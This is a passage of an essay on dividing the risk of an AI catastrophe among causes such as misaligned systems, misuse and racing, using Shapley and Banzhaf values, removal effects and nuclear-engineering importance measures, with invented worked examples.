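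Banzhaf values need some correction like this if they are used to divide a bill. In the earlier asbestos case, any 20 of the 21 companies would have caused the disease. A company makes a difference only if exactly 19 of the other 20 are present, which is true of 20 of the 1,048,576 possible sets of other companies. Without rescaling, the companies together would pay only about $400 of a $1 million claim.

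Rescaling, however, removes most of the properties that recommended the Banzhaf value, starting with the dummy player axiom. In the laboratory example, rescaling multiplies each share by 23/9.25. This raises theft's share from 3 points to 7.5, although theft adds exactly 3 points in every possible combination. The Banzhaf value leaves a large part of the other five causes' joint term unassigned, and rescaling gives some of it to theft, which plays no part in that term.

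The merging property fails as well. The rescaled shares of misaligned systems and racing sum to 15.1, but the merged cause still gets 14. Rescaling also breaks additivity, as it does for removal effects. If an analyst gives equal credence to the running example and to the model in which racing has no effect, averaging the rescaled shares gives racing 2.97 points, while averaging the risks first and then rescaling gives 2.92. Rescaling does preserve the ranking within a single risk function, but the values without rescaling already provide that.

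### Rankings that withstand noise

The main recent argument for the Banzhaf value comes from machine learning, where researchers use semivalues to measure how much each training example improves a model. Here v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same examples give different scores. Wang and Jia asked which semivalue keeps its ranking of the examples when the scores vary in this way.

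Wang and Jia call two examples distinguishable by τ if one adds on average at least τ more than the other at every set size. They define the safety margin as the smallest total error in v that could reverse the order of such a pair, where the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all sets. They prove that the margin is τ for removal effects and τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value, and that no semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. With ten players, the margins are τ for removal effects, 5.8τ for the Shapley value and 16τ for the Banzhaf value. An error does the most harm when it affects a set with a large weight, and the Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight.

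With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf margins are both 1.4τ, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the Banzhaf value in the running example.

The difference is large in experiments on bigger problems. Wang and Jia valued images from a standard collection five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. They measured agreement between the resulting rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient averaged 0.001 for removal effects, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

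A stable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia also mislabelled a tenth of the examples in 13 datasets and checked how well each measure found them. The Banzhaf value did best in six datasets and the Shapley value in three. On the Fraud dataset, the Shapley value scored 0.65 and the Banzhaf value 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

Li and Yu (2023) later found, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, that the Banzhaf value is not always the most robust when one also considers rules that set p to a number other than one half. The most robust p depends on the noise.

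Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, studied a different disturbance, in which the analyst replaces one reasonable performance measure with another. They ranked the examples in eight datasets by accuracy and by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. They then compared the two rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

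| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf rankings agreed better in all of the eight datasets except Pol. Tamine and colleagues attribute this advantage to the Banzhaf value giving most of its weight to medium-sized sets. In the Titanic data, the two measures agree most about what an example adds to sets of that size. Other functions may not follow the same pattern.

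Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, reach a less favourable result. Banzhaf rankings barely changed when they varied the treatment of very small sets, on which a model can hardly train. But when they changed the scale of the performance score or the relative cost of two kinds of error, Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings. They point out that a ranking by removal effects stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores.

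The Banzhaf ranking also depends on the scale used to measure risk. In the earlier example, where cause A always doubles the risk and cause B acts only when C is present, the Banzhaf value is 9 percentage points for B and 8.5 for A. On a log scale, A's value is almost twice B's, so the ranking reverses, as the Shapley ranking did. B has the larger removal effect on both scales.

### Is noise the right worry for risk estimates?

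Wang and Jia's guarantee depends on how they add up the errors. Suppose an analyst knows only that each risk in the table could be wrong by up to e percentage points. The difference between two causes' shares is a weighted sum of differences between rows, each of which can be off by at most 2e. The order of two distinguishable causes can therefore reverse only if e reaches τ/2, and this holds for every semivalue, including removal effects. The Banzhaf value is safer against errors of a fixed total size that could be concentrated on a few rows, but no safer against moderate errors in every row.

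Averaging over many sets helps if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel. In machine learning, the noise comes from random numbers and is largely independent, but errors in estimates of catastrophic risk probably aren't. An expert who overestimates the effect of racing will do so in every row that includes it. If the excess is 2 points in each of those rows, every semivalue raises racing's share by 2 points, however it weights the rows.

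Diehl and Wilson's finding about small sets also applies only partly to catastrophic risk. People who train models have trouble with small sets but can evaluate large ones, whereas people who estimate catastrophic risk have trouble with any world that differs much from the present one. The Banzhaf value relies mostly on worlds with about half of the listed causes removed. If most of those causes are already present, such worlds are nearly as hard to judge as a world with none of them.

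The Banzhaf value has one practical advantage that does not depend on noise. A cause's value is the average of v(S) over the combinations that include it minus the average over those that don't, so each estimate of v(S) can be used for every cause. Wang and Jia prove that, with this reuse, the number of estimates required for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of causes. They consider this simple method unique to the Banzhaf value, although *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* describes methods that weight the estimates and reuse them for the Shapley value too. With ten causes, an analyst could ask experts about 100 randomly chosen combinations instead of all 1,024. On average, the combinations would lack five of the ten causes, and only about one of the 100 would lack fewer than two.

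## What can be reported besides a single set of shares?

The Shapley and Banzhaf values each average a cause's marginal contributions into one number. An analyst can also report the range of those contributions. In the running example, each cause adds least when it comes first and most when it comes last, so its range runs from its solo effect to its removal effect. That range is 4 to 16 points for misaligned systems, 2 to 10 for misuse and 0 to 14 for racing.

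A wide range means that the share depends heavily on how the rule weights the orders. Racing's 6 points are an average over cases that run from the race doing no harm to the race adding 14 of the 20 points. Theft in the earlier laboratory example had a range of zero width because it added 3 points in every combination.

These ranges come from the interaction of the causes, so unlike error bars, they would be just as wide if the analyst knew all eight risks exactly. The upper ends can't all apply at once. For example, misaligned systems add 16 points only if they come last in the order, which leaves 4 points for misuse and racing together.

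Factors can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. The range for misaligned systems overlaps both of the others, but misaligned systems add more than misuse whether racing is present (10 against 4) or absent (4 against 2). They also add more than racing whether misuse is present (4 against 2) or absent (4 against 0). Only the order of misuse and racing varies. Racing adds more than misuse when misaligned systems are present, and less otherwise.

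A report that gives a range should also state when a cause makes its smallest and largest contributions. If two causes are both necessary for a 10 per cent risk, each has a range of 0 to 10 points, and the range is the same if either cause alone is sufficient. The difference is that a necessary cause contributes the 10 points when it comes last, and a sufficient one when it comes first. Reporting the solo and removal effects usually provides this information, but not always. If any two of three causes suffice, both effects are 0 for every cause, although each adds 10 points when it comes second.

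### Listing the joint terms

The joint terms show where the spread comes from.

| Combination | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| M alone | 4 |
| U alone | 2 |
| R alone | 0 |
| M and U | 0 |
| M and R | 6 |
| U and R | 2 |
| M, U and R | 6 |
| Sum | 20 |

Causes acting alone produce 6 of the 20 points, and combinations produce the other 14. A reader can find the effect of any intervention by crossing out rows. Ending the race removes every row that contains R and leaves a risk of 6 per cent. Preventing misuse as well leaves 4 per cent. A reader can't work out these results from the Shapley values, and the removal effects cover only one cause at a time.

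The drawback of this list is its length, since n causes give up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which is 7 here and 1,023 for ten causes. If the catastrophe has never happened, no one has frequency data for any of them. Small errors in the risks also produce large errors in the terms. The analyst calculates the term for all three causes as 20 − 6 − 10 − 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, but if each of the six non-zero estimates could be wrong by one point in either direction, the term could be anything from 0 to 12. With ten causes, the term for all of them would combine 1,024 estimates.

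One compromise is to list the single causes and the pairs, and to put everything else in one remainder. Ten causes would then need 57 estimates, but each estimate for a pair concerns a world without the other eight causes. Removal effects need only the total risk and the risk without each cause. For ten causes that makes 11 estimates, all for worlds with at most one cause missing.

A report can also give a single measure of interaction alongside the shares. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes one for groups of AI agents that learn by trial and error. Its Synergy Index subtracts the sum of the solo effects from the total, then divides the difference by the total or the sum, whichever is larger. In the running example, the index is (20 − 6)/20, or 0.7. The highest value in Weinberg's tests was 0.461, in a cooperative task.

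The index distinguishes the three models of a 10 per cent risk that have identical Shapley shares. It is 1 if both causes are necessary, 0 if each adds 5 percentage points, and −0.5 if either is sufficient. It is less informative with three causes, because it equals 1 both when all three are needed and when any two are enough. Removing one cause eliminates the risk in the first case but leaves it unchanged in the second.

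Weinberg also scores pairs of agents, but the sign of the score can mislead. His formula takes the fall in the outcome when both agents are removed and subtracts the effect of removing each one alone. For misaligned systems and racing, this gives 18 − 16 − 14 = −12, which *MACIE* would interpret as interference or redundancy. But the two causes amplify each other, with a joint term of +6. The score is negative because removing either cause already eliminates the risk they produce together. Two redundant causes of a 10 per cent risk would score +10, which *MACIE* would interpret as cooperation. An analyst who wants a positive number for amplification can subtract the two solo effects from the risk of the pair.

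### How nuclear engineers describe a rare disaster

Nuclear engineers also have to analyse disasters for which they have few or no observations. They estimate the probability that each component fails, work out from the plant's design which combinations of failures would be disastrous, and use these to calculate the total probability of disaster. *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a minimal cut set as a combination of just enough failures to cause the bad outcome. In its example, the plant loses outside power and all its emergency diesel generators fail. Adding a failure of the electric cooling pumps would make the set non-minimal, because the pumps would already have no power.

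A list of cut sets resembles the table of joint terms, and it can be short in practice. An NRC study of reactor protection systems lists the top 50 cut sets for each group of reactors it covers, and in one table the first three account for about 98 per cent of the failure probability. Cut sets also allow a check of the model that a list of shares does not. A tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (2026) recommends reading them for this purpose, for instance to look for missing single points of failure.

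Catastrophic AI risk has no design drawing to derive the combinations from, so an analyst who applies this method to it has to assume a structure. An assumed structure is still easier to criticise than 1,023 separate guesses.

Engineers summarise the cut sets with several importance measures, which are measures of how much each component matters. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) sorts them by whether the engineer knows only the structure of the system, also knows the reliability of its components, or also knows how their lifetimes are distributed.

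### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance, which dates from 1968, is the probability that a system fails when a component has failed, minus the probability that it fails when the component works. The other components keep their estimated probabilities of failure. Applied to risk, it is the average amount a cause adds, given how likely each of the other causes is to be present.

In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a 1981 report for the NRC, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip observe that setting all these probabilities to one half gives the Banzhaf value. They say that apparently no one had noticed the connection between reliability measures and game theory until then, although Shapley's and Banzhaf's work was up to two decades older than the corresponding engineering papers.

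If all three causes in the running example are certain to be present, their Birnbaum importances equal their removal effects of 16, 10 and 14. The measure is more useful when their presence is uncertain. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that systems are misaligned, a 90 per cent chance of misuse and an 80 per cent chance of racing, and that the three are independent. The overall risk is then 7.2 per cent.

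| Cause | Probability that it is present, per cent | Birnbaum importance | Fall in risk if it certainly ends | Rise in risk if it certainly occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 30 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| U | 90 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 80 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

Misaligned systems matter most if they exist, but preventing misuse would lower the risk more, because misuse is three times as likely to be present. The last column shows how much worse things would get if current protection failed, which none of the earlier measures show. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) separate these purposes, using "risk reduction worth" to help choose improvements and "risk achievement worth" to identify the features on which maintenance should concentrate. On the invented figures, a government should make preventing misuse its next improvement and take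 the most care to preserve whatever now keeps systems aligned.

Birnbaum importance also shows which estimates are most worth improving. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, suggest starting with rough figures, calculating the measure, and then looking for good data on the components that score highest. An error of 10 percentage points in the probability of misalignment changes the estimated overall risk by 1.3 points, while the same error for misuse changes it by 0.5. If the estimate for racing is much less certain, it may deserve attention first. The "uncertainty importance" in the NRC glossary accounts for this by multiplying Birnbaum importance by the standard deviation of the input. If the standard deviation is 10 points for misalignment and 30 for racing, the uncertainty importance is 1.3 points for misalignment and 1.6 for racing.

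The second and third columns of results follow from the first only because the causes are assumed to be independent. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip prove that the measures no longer agree without that assumption, and they warn that failures in nuclear plants often share a cause. The same problem would arise if general carelessness led to both racing and tolerance of misuse. The analyst would then need probabilities for combinations of causes.

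### Fussell–Vesely importance

Fussell–Vesely importance is the fraction of the risk that involves a component. In the running example, with all three causes present, the terms that include misaligned systems are 4, 6 and 6, or 80 per cent of the total of 20. The fraction is 50 per cent for misuse and 70 per cent for racing. Each fraction is the cause's removal effect divided by the total, and the three fractions add up to 200 per cent.

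Engineers accept that these fractions overlap because they use them to decide what to repair, not to divide a total. Repairing either failure in a two-failure combination eliminates that combination, so each repair should get full credit for it when engineers compare the two. Safety systems have backups so that no single failure is enough. Most of the important combinations therefore involve several failures, which makes the overlap inevitable.

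The sum counts each combination of causes once for every member, so a sum of 200 per cent means that a point of risk depends on two causes on average. This interpretation does not hold when some joint terms are negative.

Fussell–Vesely importance has two definitions, which usually agree but can differ greatly. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, use the name for the probability that at least one cut set containing the component has failed, divided by the total. They use "fractional contribution" for the fraction of risk that would vanish if the component could never fail. In the NRC glossary, "Fussell–Vesely" means the second quantity.

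Their example has three components, A, B and C, and the system fails if any two of them fail. Each component belongs to two of the three cut sets. The table applies both definitions to this example, using invented probabilities.

| Probability that each component fails, per cent | Risk in cut sets containing A, as a fraction | Risk removed by perfecting A, as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8 per cent | 66.4 per cent |
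| 50 | 75 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 100 | 100 per cent | 0 |

When components are reliable, two cut sets rarely fail together, so the definitions give nearly the same result. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip note that the measure was meant for such safety systems. When all the failures have happened, every component is involved in the whole risk, but repairing one removes none of it. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes risk-analysis software, recommend using the fraction removed to set priorities. Their recommendation seems right for catastrophic risk too, where an analyst may well assume most of the causes are present.

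### Barlow–Proschan importance

Barlow–Proschan importance is the probability that a given component's failure is the one that brings the system down. Unlike the other two measures, it adds up to 100 per cent across components. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip compare the component that brings the system down to the straw that breaks the camel's back. A component that always fails earlier than the system has an importance of zero.

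This gives the Shapley value a physical meaning. Suppose the causes appear one at a time, every order is equally likely, and none of them goes away. If a catastrophe becomes inevitable as soon as the causes present are enough for it, misaligned systems have a 9 per cent chance of being the cause that makes it inevitable, misuse 5 per cent and racing 6 per cent. Dividing these by their total of 20 per cent gives Barlow–Proschan importances of 45, 25 and 30 per cent.

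*On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2011) covers the case where some orders are more likely than others. The importances still add up to 100 per cent, but the weights now depend on the timing. The paper gives a simple formula for failure times with constant rates. In the example, if racing arrives at three times the rate of each of the other causes, the formula lowers racing's share from 6 points to 2.6 and raises misaligned systems to 11.2 and misuse to 6.2. Racing's share falls, although it is as dangerous as before, because it now tends to be in place already when a later cause proves decisive.

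When components can be repaired, the share of system failures that each one triggers can also differ from its Shapley share. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip analyse a system that fails if component 3 and at least one of components 1 and 2 are out of order. The polluted pond has the same structure, so component 3 again has a Shapley share of two-thirds. But if components fail and return to service at random, component 3 triggers half of the system failures when all three are nearly always working, and almost all of them when all three are nearly always broken. The shares match Shapley's only if each component is out of order two-thirds of the time.

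The last-straw reading supports the Shapley value only under conditions that catastrophic risk probably doesn't meet, because races between developers can stop and resume, and laboratories can correct unsafe systems. It is also a poor guide to prevention, since removing a cause that always arrives early may prevent the catastrophe just as surely as removing the last to arrive.

### Will readers add them up anyway?

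Engineers know that the fractions overlap, but other readers may not, and the usual wording can mislead them. *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) calls Fussell-Vesely importance the most commonly used importance measure for fault trees and defines it as the proportion of the failure probability "attributable" to an event. Someone who reads that 80 per cent of a risk is attributable to one cause will naturally assume that the other causes account for the remaining 20 per cent.

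Instead of reporting shares, analysts can describe the effect of an action, such as "ending the race would lower the risk from 20 to 6 per cent". They can also include one joint intervention to warn readers against adding the separate effects. Preventing misuse alone lowers the risk by 10 points and ending the race alone lowers it by 14, but doing both lowers it by 16, not 24.

Charts need more care. A bar chart of the risk that remains after each intervention would show 4, 10 and 6 per cent. Because these happen to add up to 20, readers could easily mistake them for shares and conclude that misuse, the cause whose removal helps least, had the largest share.

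Readers may misunderstand shares that add up in a different way, by taking racing's 6 points for the effect of ending the race. Both kinds of figure need an explanation, but readers can see that they have misunderstood removal effects once the sum passes 100 per cent, whereas they can't see the error about shares from a pie chart.

### Budgets and headlines

A second complaint is that newspapers and finance ministries want a single total. They can use the total risk, which is 20 per cent whether or not anyone divides it into shares. A headline can also give one removal effect without mentioning the others.

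A budget need not be divided in proportion to shares of risk, even though it has to add up. Suppose that a government has $30 billion, and that preventing misuse costs $10 billion, ending the race $20 billion and making the systems safe $40 billion, with no benefit from partial spending. Dividing the money by Shapley value would allot $7.5 billion to misuse, $9 billion to racing and $13.5 billion to misaligned systems, which is too little to fix any of the three. Spending it all on misuse and racing would lower the risk to 4 per cent. The government can find that plan without the shares if it knows what each measure costs and the risk from each combination of causes.

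The objection is stronger when the figures themselves are amounts that somebody must pay, as in the compensation fund discussed earlier.

### Choosing the flattering measure

The most serious objection to reporting several measures is that an author can choose whichever gives a convenient answer. A laboratory could truthfully report that racing adds 0 points by itself, while a campaigner could truthfully report that it is involved in 70 per cent of the risk. According to *Agents that Matter* (2026), some researchers who study AI agents already use removal effects while others use Shapley values, and it remains unclear how such choices affect the results. The method of removal also matters, because deleting agents outright concentrates the credit on roles the system can't run without, such as the orchestrator, which directs the other agents.

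Authors can commit to a measure, a list of causes, a baseline and a scale before they estimate any risks. This only partly guards against bias. An amplifier such as racing has little or no solo effect by definition, so anyone who wanted to make racing look less important could choose solo effects in advance without knowing any numbers. Authors therefore need a reason for their choice, and the decision at hand can supply one. If a government is considering whether to end the race, the relevant measure is the removal effect, whatever its size. It also helps if different people choose the measure and estimate the risks, since an author who has fixed the measure can still adjust the estimates.

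Another remedy is to print all the usual measures together, so that readers who see one also see the others. The NRC study of reactor protection systems, for example, lists its cut sets and gives separate tables sorted by Fussell–Vesely importance, risk increase and Birnbaum importance.

If everyone had to publish only Shapley values, analysts would no longer choose the attribution method, but they would still choose the baseline, the list of causes and the scale. Readers can't identify those choices from a single column of numbers that adds up to the total.

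### Publishing the risk function

An analyst can also publish v(S) itself, which takes eight numbers in the running example. Readers can then calculate any measure they prefer and see which estimates it depends on. If a reader thinks that racing alone would bring a 3 per cent risk, not 0, changing that number moves the Shapley values from 9, 5 and 6 to 8.5, 4.5 and 7, but leaves the removal effects at 16, 10 and 14. Two people who disagree about the risk from racing alone can therefore still agree about how much ending the race would reduce the risk.

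With ten causes, the full table would be too long to read but could still be provided as a file. If the analyst evaluated only a sample of the combinations, readers who knew how the sample was drawn could reuse it for their own estimates, including the total share of a group of causes, as *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* notes.

A published table may look more reliable than it is, because most of its rows are judgements about hypothetical cases. In *Agents that Matter*, where researchers could run the system, a language model's judgements of what would have happened without an agent did not faithfully reproduce the effect of deleting it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every row rests on imagined removals of this kind. The table should show who made each estimate and how far the estimators disagreed, and a row should be left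 blank if no one could give it a meaning. *Agents that Matter* mentions one such case, a system that may not run at all without its orchestrator. Calculating the Shapley value requires a number for every row, so an analyst who publishes only the shares has filled in those blanks without disclosing it.

Detailed tables could also help an attacker. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip remark that anyone planning sabotage would be interested in how much the risk rises when a working component is broken. Categories as broad as misuse and racing would not help an attacker, but a table of the safeguards at a particular laboratory might, so whoever compiles it would have good reason to show it only to a regulator or an auditor.
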